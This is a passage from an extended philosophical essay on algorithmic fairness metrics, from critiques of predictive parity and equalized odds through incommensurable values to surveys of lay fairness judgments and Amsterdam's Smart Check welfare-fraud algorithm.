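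Few of the philosophers who defend a metric hold the second assumption. Hedden thinks we may have good reason to abandon a fair predictor because of its effects, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommended no metric. Green and Hu do not dismiss the metrics. They call the procedural and statistical approaches both necessary, but neither sufficient. Lily Hu later wrote the paper on what Emily's score of 8 means, where she argues from premises that defenders of calibration accept.

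### Does it help to make the numbers match?

Some companies do make the assumption that philosophers deny making. Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* quotes the hiring firm pymetrics, which relied only on demographic parity when it called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias."

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on fairness metrics goes wrong because it is a small-scale version of what political philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just world, measures how far the actual world falls short, and recommends whatever narrows the gap. A non-ideal theorist starts from an actual injustice, looks for its causes, and asks who has the power and the duty to remove it. In work on fairness metrics, researchers imagine a world in which some statistic is equal for every group, then adjust an algorithm until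 the statistic is equal in the actual world. Fazelpour and Lipton deny the assumption that shrinking the gap makes things fairer.

Their best example comes from earlier work by Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, who used data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They considered algorithms that are barred from using an applicant's sex but must admit men and women at equal rates. Such an algorithm has to favour traits that are more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction. This helps women in that field, which already has many, but hurts women who apply to work on machine learning, where they are scarce, because they resemble the male applicants. Admission rates end up equal, but women have a reason to avoid the fields that most lack them.

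Someone who chose demographic parity to help women has to answer this example, because in it parity fails to serve that aim. This criticism is close to the second stage of MacIntyre's account, in which a critic finds that a rival view fails by its own standards.

Another of their cases concerns a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts. If we treat each refusal as a flag, his false positive rate is 100% and his false negative rate is zero for every group, so he satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. The prisoners still have a serious complaint, because he never considered what each of them was due. Fazelpour and Lipton add that the metrics leave out history. At American universities, white students are underrepresented relative to Asian students, and black students relative to white students, but a simple parity metric does not distinguish between these gaps.

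On this view, the impossibility results are "frank affirmations of the fact that we do not live in an ideal world". A decision-maker controls only the predictions. The group differences in the data come from society as a whole, and nobody should expect one court or bank to cancel them all by adjusting its scores.

Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Fazelpour and Lipton call many metrics "useful diagnostics" that can alert people to a disparity worth investigating. Hedden and Long say much the same about the metrics they reject as definitions of fairness. Defenders would still object that somebody has to decide which disparities to investigate first, and Fazelpour and Lipton concede that their approach supplies no formula for deciding.

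### Starting from the people who are harmed

In *Algorithmic Injustices*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2019) argued that algorithmic injustice calls for a fundamental rethinking beyond technical solutions, and proposed a relational ethics centred on vulnerable groups. She denies that a neutral observer can first define fairness and then check how each group is doing. *Against Relationality*, St Johns's reply to her, describes her target as a western rationalism that claims to be "value-free, neutral, and amoral" and gives its results a "veneer of objectivity". *Five views on the foundations of data science* restates her related point that people who set out to "fix" bias assume there is a single correct answer.

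Birhane's later entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports some of the most sweeping criticism in this literature, including the view that a one-off metric is "devoid of social or moral significance" as well as inadequate for structural problems. It also reports the objection that the term "algorithmic bias" is abstract enough to make racism sound like an unintended technical fault. It describes how facial recognition researchers moved from measuring accuracy to asking whether anyone should use the technology, since even a perfectly accurate system would let the police watch everyone.

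The exclusion that Wee describes seems to occur here. If a metric has no moral significance, supporters of equalized odds and of calibration are both wasting their time. The disagreement also extends from fairness to objectivity, and then to what counts as knowledge.

But the same entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science praises audits as an effective way to oversee AI, and names ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as one of the audits that established the practice. It also credits a study that found unequal performance by sex and skin colour in three commercial facial recognition products. Both investigations compared error rates between groups, so someone who values them can't consistently hold that a difference in error rates means nothing. Birhane more plausibly rejects the belief that equal error rates would be enough, which most philosophers on the other side also reject.

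It is less clear whether defenders accept her starting point. They can agree that a tool's victims know things about it that its designers don't. They are less likely to agree that this knowledge should settle the matter, because vulnerable people can want incompatible things. A young man in a poor neighbourhood may be wrongly flagged, and his neighbour may be robbed by someone the court released. Putting both of them at the centre doesn't determine whose interests should prevail, and one way to start deciding is to count how often each kind of mistake happens.

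One might expect cultural distance to produce a deeper split. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 people who worked with marginalised communities in India, and concluded that conventional fairness research assumes Western conditions. They challenged the assumption that data represent people reliably. About half of Indians, disproportionately women and rural people, then had no internet access, so an algorithm trained on online records would have little data about them. American research concentrates on race and sex, whereas caste and religion matter at least as much in India. The researchers also found that developers applied lower standards to Indian users than to Western ones, and that public enthusiasm for AI discouraged people from questioning it.

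Most of these are factual claims that a defender of any metric can accept. Chouldechova had made a similar point about Florida, where arrests are a poor record of crime. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that adapting the metrics to local groups, for example by calculating them for caste instead of race, could be mere window dressing when the people they are meant to protect are so far from those who build the system. A false positive rate can't include people who were never in the data, and a right to complain is little use to someone who has nobody to complain to. Researchers in India therefore have other problems to fix before they choose a metric, but these problems give them no reason to think that wrongly refusing loans to people of one caste would be fair.

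### Many answers from one set of categories

Some computer scientists have responded to complaints like these by offering more choice. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, for example, lets users choose from many metrics, and other researchers train systems to give several reasonable answers to a contested question. Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that this variety can leave the underlying categories unchanged, so that a system is "pluralistic at the output layer but monistic at the ontological layer". "Ontological" here refers to what the system treats as existing and measurable.

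Mushkani describes a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Over two years, participants from community organisations suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and a majority vote decided which image in each pair was preferred and which was rejected. Many comparisons were neutral, which might have meant that the image showed too little or that the question made no sense for that street, but the training method could not represent such distinctions.

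In a related project, participants rated how inclusive streets were. They connected inclusion with being accepted and feeling that they belonged, while a model given only photographs tended to reduce it to how a street looked.

Mushkani writes about cities, but the argument applies well to fairness metrics. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that all the statistical metrics use the same four inputs: the facts about a person, the person's group, the recorded outcome and the prediction. A court can consider many metrics without asking whether an arrest was the right outcome to record, or whether "black" and "white" were the right groups. Pluralism about metrics would therefore not by itself satisfy a critic who objects to the categories.

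A defender of the metrics will say that nobody can compute anything without categories, and Mushkani agrees. Mushkani considers simplifying legitimate if its purpose is limited, someone records the alternatives and the dissent, and the people affected can have the categories changed. A supporter of calibration could make the same procedural demands.

Some critics want to keep part of their subject out of the statistics. Green warns that turning substantive equality into a formal model would "narrow and distort the concept", which sounds like a claim of conceptual incommensurability. Others have tried to formalise at least some of that subject. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, faults earlier research for treating people as isolated data points, and develops formal methods for networks and rankings. A navigation app, for example, may speed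 up traffic overall but ruin the shops in one neighbourhood by sending everyone round it. Nobody there has received a wrong prediction, but one can still measure what they lost. Green could fairly answer that this captures the loss but leaves out the domination. But he explains domination in ordinary English, so a computer scientist can understand it even if it is hard to put into equations.

Shakeri (2026) rejects the question most radically. *The Metaphysics We Train* draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology leads us to see everything as a resource to be ordered and controlled. Shakeri argues that fairness methods belong to this way of seeing because they improve calculation "without questioning the primacy of calculation itself". No error rate could answer this objection, because Shakeri objects to using rates as answers at all.

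That premise comes from Heidegger, and few defenders of a metric would grant it, though they probably share some of the intuition behind it. Most of us would be appalled if a court convicted a man of theft only because 95% of the people in the room with him had stolen something, even though he would probably be guilty. Someone who feels this already accepts that calculation has limits, and can discuss whether bail decisions are beyond those limits. Shakeri asks people to learn to recognise "when calculation itself may be the wrong mode of engagement", not to abandon the methods.

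### Who owes whom a justification?

Most of the replies so far concede that the critics have a point but deny that it makes metrics useless. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) instead dispute the critics' right to impose their view. They imagine a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears once we account for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people will call the algorithm unbiased because it is accurate, and others will call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse.

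Muralidharan and colleagues argue that calling an algorithm biased, in a law or a campaign, is demanding that somebody change it, and that one may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist even when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were adequately motivated to do what is right. They think structural accounts of bias fail this requirement because those accounts assume that justice is egalitarian and that it is wrong to contribute in any way to an unjust situation. On their view, an algorithm would count as biased only if one could justify to every reasonable person the claim that using it wrongfully causes or worsens unjust inequality.

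This reply is closer to a claim of incommensurable standards than anything the critics say. If two people could reason perfectly from equally good evidence and still disagree about whether the bank is biased, no further argument is guaranteed to make them agree. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a rule for living with the disagreement, under which the least demanding reasonable theory prevails in public.

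The rule has an obvious weakness. In the bank's case, the least demanding theory lets the bank carry on, so the people who wanted change lose whenever reasonable people disagree. They could say that a refused loan is also an imposition, and that detention before trial is a far heavier one than a demand to stop using a program. Someone could also reasonably reject the rule itself, and then it seems to forbid its own enforcement.

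Even so, both sides give similar reasons for their positions. Muralidharan and colleagues think it is authoritarian to press a demand that people can reasonably reject, because doing so fails to treat them as moral equals. Green wants institutions reformed because everyone is owed equal respect. Each could use the other's reason in the bank's case. They would then have to argue about whether the bank's managers or the applicants they turn away are being denied equal respect.

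## Can both sides understand each other and still lack a common scale of value?

A judge who has followed the argument over COMPAS may want a risk tool's flags to be equally reliable for every group and its error rates to be equal across groups. She understands both aims and has only one set of standards, so the other two kinds of incommensurability (untranslatable concepts and rival standards of justification) don't apply to her. She may still be unable to say which aim matters more.

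If both sides understand each other but lack a common scale of value, their disagreement comes from the values themselves. Two well-informed people could then choose different tools without either making a mistake, because their shared question would have no single best answer.

A choice can be easy even without a common measure. With a cardinal scale, we can say how much better one thing is than another; with an ordinal ranking, we can say only which is better. Nobody has a unit for comparing the enjoyment of falling in love with that of watching television, but few people would struggle to rank them. Cases where we can't even rank the options are more troubling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for the more extreme case in which they stand in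 no positive relation of value.

### A slightly better tool

Philosophers usually use the small-improvement argument to argue that such cases exist. Suppose a county has to choose a risk tool for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. Tool A satisfies predictive parity and tool B satisfies equalized odds. Tool A+ is identical to A except that it raises seven fewer false flags.

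| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, first and second group | 20%, 5% | 19%, 4.75% | 10%, 10% |
| False negative rate, first and second group | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 30%, 30% |
| Positive predictive value, first and second group | 80%, 80% | 80.8%, 80.8% | 87.5%, 63.6% |
| People wrongly flagged | 140 | 133 | 130 |
| Reoffenders missed | 140 | 140 | 210 |

The judge compares the tools with respect to fairness:

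1. Neither A nor B is fairer than the other.
2. A+ is fairer than A, because it wrongly flags fewer people in each group and narrows the gap between their false positive rates.
3. A+ is not fairer than B.
4. If A and B were equally fair, anything fairer than A would also be fairer than B, so A+ would be.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally fair, and neither is fairer than the other.

The third premise is plausible because someone torn between A and B would hardly change her mind over seven fewer false flags among 2,000 people. If she had thought A and B exactly equal, even one fewer false flag should have been enough to decide between them. A+ also has to be fairer than A, since a lower price alone would make it a better purchase but no fairer.

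This argument is about particular tools, not the metrics in general. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that incommensurability holds between options rather than the objectives behind them. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper can still prefer three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges. Similarly, if a new version of A cut the gap in false positive rates to one percentage point, most people who had been torn would choose it over B.

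### Why might neither be fairer?

Sahlgren and Laitinen's *Computing Apples and Oranges?* compares several explanations, using the example of a company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist who has worked in industry. A program ranks Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters then wonder whether any program could rank Alex against Connie. The explanations also apply to A and B.

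The philosopher Donald Regan thought that a complete ranking always exists, even if we don't know it. On his view, Alex is either better than Connie, worse or exactly as good, and the same is true of the two risk tools, so one of the argument's first three premises must be false. If he is right, an ideal program could rank every candidate correctly and an ideal judge could rank every risk tool. The county should therefore keep looking for reasons to prefer one of the two tools.

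Ruth Chang objects that people can be torn even when they have nothing left to learn. Someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet may find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. The objection is weaker for fairness, because people are the final authority on what tastes good to them but not on what is fair. Someone torn between two fairness metrics may have missed an argument. Hedden's coin example and Long's essay example have changed how philosophers see the metrics, and there is no reason to think they will be the last to do so.

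Another explanation is vagueness. If one man has fewer hairs and another has thinner ones, it may be indeterminate which of them is balder. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that value comparisons are often like this because the exchange rate between different considerations is vague. Suppose we give each tool a penalty for unfairness, with both gaps in percentage points:

penalty = gap in positive predictive value + α × gap in false positive rate

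Here α is the exchange rate between the two gaps. Suppose also that our idea of fairness only narrows α to between 1 and 2.

| | Penalty if α = 1 | Penalty if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 30 |
| A+ | 14.25 | 28.5 |
| B | about 24 | about 24 |

A is fairer than B at one end of the range and less fair at the other, so it is indeterminate which is fairer. A+ is fairer than A at every exchange rate but still less fair than B when α is 2. A larger improvement, to a gap of 10 points in false positive rates, would make A fairer than B throughout the range, because its penalty would be at most 20.

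John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability in the strict sense. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Erik Carlson answered with two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, but it may be indeterminate whether Alf is better or merely equal. Elson thinks that such cases refute the principle, and instead defends the vagueness view as more economical, since everyone already has to accept that words like "bald" and "stingy" are vague, and adding a more mysterious phenomenon requires a reason. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related criticism that the argument in its title cannot distinguish incomparability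 from this kind of vagueness.

Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Two things on a par are comparable, but their differences are too great for them to be equal. Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable by imagining a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Since Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and such small steps can't make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that similar steps could prove that a single grain of sand is a heap.

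Parity would complicate any ranking of tools. Tools A and A+ could both be on a par with tool B, even though A+ is better than A. Sahlgren and Laitinen conclude that a program that tracked parity would have to produce a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked.

Chang and Elson also disagree about whether informed people have anything left to argue about. Chang thinks we can settle a borderline case of baldness by tossing a coin, whereas two people who disagree about Mozart and Michelangelo still have a real dispute. Elson replies that it is inconsistent to think both that neither artist is more creative and that Mozart should win on grounds of creativity. Few people would want a court to choose its fairness metric by coin toss, which supports Chang. But Elson's reply fits the COMPAS dispute well. Northpointe and ProPublica each argued that its own statistics were the ones that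 mattered, so neither can have thought the two metrics were on a par.

Nien-hê Hsieh suggested that some values are clumpy. A teacher may give the same grade to two essays of slightly different quality, and at that level of detail they are equally good. On this view, A, A+ and B could all belong to one clump of reasonably fair tools and be exactly equal. The second premise of the small-improvement argument would then be false, because A+ would be fairer than A only on a finer scale. The county could choose among them on other grounds, such as cost. The view is weakest at the boundaries between clumps, where one fewer false flag could lift a tool into a higher clump. Someone also has to decide how coarse the grades should be.

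The choice of explanation can matter in law. Sahlgren and Laitinen cite a Finnish rule that lets employers choosing among people with "roughly the same qualifications" favour an applicant from an underrepresented group. If roughly similar applicants are on a par, or belong to the same clump, the employer never hires a worse candidate. If Regan is right, the employer may be hiring a slightly worse one and needs another justification, such as equity.

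### Distances between applicants

Incommensurable values cause a special problem for individual fairness, because it requires someone to express how similar two people are as a number. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) imagines a university whose values include intellectual achievement, community and diversity. Two applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide.

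Suppose that Alice is the ideal applicant, and that d is a person's distance from Alice. Fleisher argues that the distances would have to meet three conditions:

- d(Bridget) = d(Claire at 1300), because the committee prefers neither.
- d(Bridget) = d(Claire at 1320), for the same reason.
- d(Claire at 1320) < d(Claire at 1300), because Claire's application has improved.

The first two conditions make Claire's distances equal and the third makes them unequal, so no numbers can satisfy all three. This holds even if being undecided about two people is different from finding them equal, because unequal distances would mean that one applicant is closer to the ideal, which the committee doesn't believe.

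The committee could ignore the 20 points and use a slightly inaccurate distance. That would often be good enough, since individual fairness only limits how far two people's chances may differ. But small inaccuracies add up, and a committee that ignored 20 points fifteen times would treat scores of 1300 and 1600 alike. Fleisher's argument therefore rules out a perfectly accurate distance but not a useful one, and he accepts individual fairness as one tool among several.

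He also considers replacing distances with a partial ordering, but says it would have to rank Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied. That seems wrong, because a partial ordering can put Claire at 1320 above Claire at 1300 and leave Bridget unranked against both. His stronger objection is that an ordering doesn't show how far apart two people are, so it can't limit how differently an institution may treat them as precisely as a distance can.

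Fleisher thinks group metrics probably avoid the problem, since one can calculate error rates without measuring how similar any two people are. This is true once someone has chosen a group metric, but the judge who must choose between A and B faces the problem again.

### Commitment and politics

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choosing a fairness metric is a hard choice in Chang's sense, a choice between options on a par. He says that fairness is essentially contested and that the impossibility results show any metric will violate some of our intuitions. When the facts give us no decisive reason, "we must commit". In Chang's theory, people create new reasons by putting their will behind an option, as they do when they commit to a cause or a person. The alternative is to drift into an option without standing behind it. Goodman concludes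 that people must make this commitment themselves rather than delegate it to AI.

Goodman concludes too quickly that fairness metrics are on a par. Two metrics can conflict even if one is plainly better, and he applies the small-improvement argument to desserts but not to metrics. His list of metrics includes fairness through unawareness, which an algorithm satisfies as long as it doesn't explicitly use sex. Hardly anyone who accepts Hellman's reasons for letting algorithms use race would consider that metric on a par with equalized odds.

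Commitment also works better for one person than for a county. Someone who commits to a career in music has a reason to practise. A county's commitment to tool A gives its officials a reason to apply A consistently, but it is less clear what reason it gives a wrongly flagged defendant who would have chosen B.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) address this difficulty in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They reinterpret parity for situations where many people with different interests and unequal power have a stake in a system, and conclude that hard choices are inherently political. They want developers to give the people affected ways to object, and to keep open the option of not building the system. The conclusion that these choices are political doesn't depend on parity. If every defendant thought B clearly fairer and every victim of crime thought A clearly fairer, nobody would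 be torn, but the county would still have a political conflict.

Sahlgren and Laitinen think the two proposals are compatible, since a group can commit to a metric much as a person can. They object to treating every conflict between metrics as a hard choice, because that rules out the possibility that one answer is fairer. For example, voters might choose the metric that most helps the worst-off people, but perhaps the county should choose that metric because fairness requires it, however people vote. They suggest we can compare metrics as contributions to overall fairness, and describe them as applicants for the job of best conception of fairness, which we test, compare for strengths and weaknesses, and replace with better ones that we build.

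This is a fair description of what philosophers have done with equalized odds and calibration. But a shared value doesn't guarantee a ranking. Mozart and Michelangelo can both be judged on creativity, yet Sahlgren and Laitinen themselves say the result of comparing the two remains puzzling. Their reply shows that it makes sense to ask which tool is fairer overall, but the answer could still be that neither is.

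Sahlgren and Laitinen also point out that some conflicts between metrics depend on circumstances that can change, such as unequal base rates. They therefore recommend a transitional approach, in which institutions work towards circumstances that remove the conflict. In the meantime, institutions may have to settle for a second-best option, which the judge still has to choose.

### Can one formula weigh both?

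Engineers often avoid the difficulty by choosing fixed weights. Wang describes how the software in a self-driving car gives each possible path a single score, a weighted sum of factors such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment. A county could do the same by setting α at 1.5 in the formula for unfairness. A would then have a penalty of 22.5 and narrowly beat B.

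Whether this is defensible depends on why the choice was hard. If Regan is right, 1.5 is an estimate of the true exchange rate, and critics can object only that it is a bad estimate. If the exchange rate is vague, the county may stipulate any value in the range, but it shouldn't tell defendants that A really is fairer. Elson similarly says that when hiring committees count research as exactly one-third of a candidate's merit, the exercise is often arbitrary. If fairness is clumpy, the county can use the formula to sort tools into grades, as long as it ignores small differences within a grade.

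Parity is harder to fit into a formula, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. A fixed weight could at most record a commitment the county had already made. Giving each tool a range of scores wouldn't help either, according to *Parity, interval value, and choice*, which argues that such ranges are incompatible with parity. One problem with ranges in the example is that A's penalty (15 to 30) overlaps with A+'s (14.25 to 28.5), even though A+ is better at every exchange rate.

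A weighted formula is least defensible if the values are fully incomparable. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that for some conflicts of values "there are no correct weights", not even undiscovered ones. Some engineers avoid weights by listing every option for which any improvement in one respect would make it worse in another. In the county's case, this would eliminate A and leave A+ and B. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the weighing, since the county must still pick one. Wang adds that such a list doesn't show why the remaining options are hard to rank, or even whether they are, since it could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

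Wang's alternative is to calculate the result with several permissible weightings and act only if the results agree. With α at 1, 1.5 and 2, A+ always ranks above A, but the ranking of A+ and B depends on the weighting, so the county can see that this choice is hard. Someone still has to decide which weightings are permissible. A firm supporter of predictive parity might say that α can't be more than 1, so A wins, while a firm supporter of equalized odds might say that it can't be less than 2, so B wins. They could agree about the formula and every figure in the table and disagree only about α.

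## What happens when people and institutions have to choose?

If two people agree about every figure and differ only over how much a gap in false positive rates should count, they have an ordinary disagreement. Researchers have tried to find out whether real disagreements are like that by asking students, survey panels and a lender's staff. Amsterdam built a program around one metric, and American officials are now fighting over which of two standards of discrimination the law should enforce.

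### What an hour's discussion changed

If people disagree about COMPAS because they don't know that the metrics conflict, telling them should reduce the disagreement. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour of lecture and discussion. The students had read ProPublica's article, and the lecture explained that the article relied on one of several definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once. Several students said this was a useful corrective.

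The hour hardly changed their views on whether COMPAS was unfair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant definitely unfair, the men's average went from 5.3 to 5.2 and the women's from 5.5 to 4.9, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Their views on whether courts should use programs instead of human judges changed much more. The men's average rose from 3.6 to 4.6 and the women's from 2.8 to 3.9. Pierson suggests that it may be easier to change people's minds about objective matters, such as who predicts better, than about which definition of fairness is best.

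That is plausible, but the students may also have thought COMPAS unfair for reasons the lecture did not address. After the lecture, they were more opposed to companies keeping such programs secret, as Northpointe does with its calculation.

Pierson also found that men and women differed. In a separate sample of 163 people recruited through social media, women averaged 5.0 and men 3.9 on whether to accept less accurate risk predictions in order to reduce racial disparities. Discussion did not consistently narrow the gaps between the sexes or the spread of answers among the students. These results help explain where disagreements come from, but they provide little evidence about whether people share reasons. For example, if a program steers a woman away from science courses, she may know something about it that a man could learn from her.

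### Similar reasoning about different facts

Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about morals. They asked 576 Americans whether it was fair for a program to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire when a court decides on bail. Of these, 196 were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other 380 came from a panel chosen to resemble the population.

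In the Mechanical Turk group, about 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and the defendant's own criminal record. The group split almost evenly over personality (46% fair, 44% unfair), which the questionnaire measures by asking, for instance, whether defendants can "sweet talk" people. Two-thirds thought it unfair to use the criminal records of family and friends.

The respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties:

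- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether people can change it by choice
- whether it can cause someone to break bail
- whether using it can cause a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group can cause it

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a single statistical model to predict, from a person's eight ratings, whether that person would call the information fair to use. If people weighed the properties in very different ways, one model could not work for most of them. The model was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk group and 87% for the panel. Always guessing the majority's answer for each kind of information would have been right about 72% of the time for the Mechanical Turk group.

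The respondents disagreed much more about the ratings themselves, especially those about causes. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement on the last two properties stayed below 0.2 for every kind of information. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly reason alike about fairness but disagree about what causes what, a disagreement that data might one day settle.

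This seems to strongly support the view that people share a question, but the study's evidence is weaker than it looks. Calling information "relevant for making this decision" is close to calling it fair to use, so some people may have decided whether it was fair before rating its relevance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked whether asking about fairness distorted the ratings, and people who were never asked about it gave similar ones. But someone can still call a question about their friends irrelevant because they disapprove of it, even if no researcher mentions fairness.

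A bigger problem is that only the two properties concerned with protected groups failed to improve the model significantly. People reasoned alike about relevance and reliability, but the dispute over metrics is about groups. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a later study of 329 people, found that political views were significantly related to judgments about fairness. Liberals and conservatives might hold different moral standards, or only different beliefs about why people commit crimes.

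### Choosing from a menu

Unlike those two studies, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose a metric. The 30 participants, who had no expertise in AI, took part in sessions of nearly two hours. Each examined a program that rated applicants' credit as good or bad, using a German dataset of 1,000 people. They chose which characteristics to protect, picked a metric for each one, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. They could choose from eight metrics, presented with explanations and worked figures, or invent their own.

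The analysis covers 26 of the participants, who made 128 choices in total. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. This metric measures whether the same applicant would get the same answer if, say, only their age were different. Participants invented a metric 28 times, mostly by combining two from the menu. They chose equal opportunity 20 times and equalized odds 10 times. Nobody chose demographic parity. The menu also included a version of predictive parity, which, based on the published counts, participants chose on its own at most three times.

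Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different characteristics, so it would be misleading to call them supporters of any one metric. Someone might want equalized odds for foreign workers and counterfactual fairness for age, and have a reason for each. Sixteen people wanted to protect characteristics such as sex or age because these had nothing to do with repaying a loan. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, reports that relevance was also among the most important considerations in the 2018 survey. Ten people changed their priorities when given a chance to reconsider, seven of them because they now thought a characteristic less relevant.

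The combinations are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues told participants that metrics might conflict, but those who wanted two at once never had to give one up. Participants were also strict, usually tolerating a deviation of less than 6%, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. They might have been less strict if they had seen what they would have to give up. And 29 of the 30 had a university degree, so they were not typical borrowers.

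The four people left out of the analysis matter most for the question of shared frameworks. They wanted the program to use whatever information best showed whether an applicant could afford the loan. Two of them also stressed that everyone should go through the same procedure, which one called "fairer than fair". None of the four judged the program by comparing outcomes across groups. Luo and colleagues reasonably excluded them because the study was about how people assess outcomes. But the remaining 26 had all accepted the presupposition behind the menu, so we can't tell from the study how many people would reject it.

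Open discussion avoids part of this problem. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects who gets funded. The employees came from five departments. Some knew the lenders best, while others worked with the local organisations that support borrowers.

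Kiva employees talked about distribution, such as how quickly different borrowers get their money, but they also worried about how Kiva presents people. Lenders respond to a large, clear photograph of a smiling face, and one employee thought it unfair to prime them in this way. Error rates don't measure whether a photograph respects the person in it. Another issue was who should decide. One employee suggested rotating loans around the site, like stalls at a farmers' market, so that everyone gets a good spot for a while. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved their money.

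The employees in each workshop agreed on three indicators of fairness, but nobody could say how to combine them into one verdict. They understood one another's concerns but lacked a common scale, which looks more like value incommensurability than a clash of frameworks. However, they shared an employer whose mission is to help poor borrowers, and no borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers also set the task by asking how to maximise fairness for a borrower or a lender.

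Every study's questions take something for granted. Pierson's question about racial disparities included the premise that reducing them would make the program less accurate. The 2018 survey asked what information a bail program should use, and its scale didn't let respondents say that courts should not predict crime. The surveys recorded what people concluded, and sometimes why, but they did not test whether people's standards were incommensurable. To do that, a researcher would have to show people an opponent's argument and ask whether they give it any weight, even if they reject its conclusion.

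### Amsterdam picks a metric

Many organisations never make a deliberate choice. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that fairness often lost out to deadlines, missing features and the model's performance. Amsterdam took more care than most with Smart Check, a program meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than human caseworkers.

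Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the city's code and documents, and on tests the city ran on its own data for the journalists. The program used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them explicitly sex or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations, which had depended partly on caseworkers' subjective judgment. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation.

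The city first tried the program on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts re-examine them without consequences for the applicants. The results for people with and without Dutch nationality were as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
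| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As in Broward, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. The city had to decide which of these two measures should count.

The city chose the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because a needless investigation harms people and the groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the last row, Northpointe's kind of measure, because it thought that row was about the efficiency of the predictions and reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups. A supporter of predictive parity could dispute this reasoning but would have no trouble understanding it.

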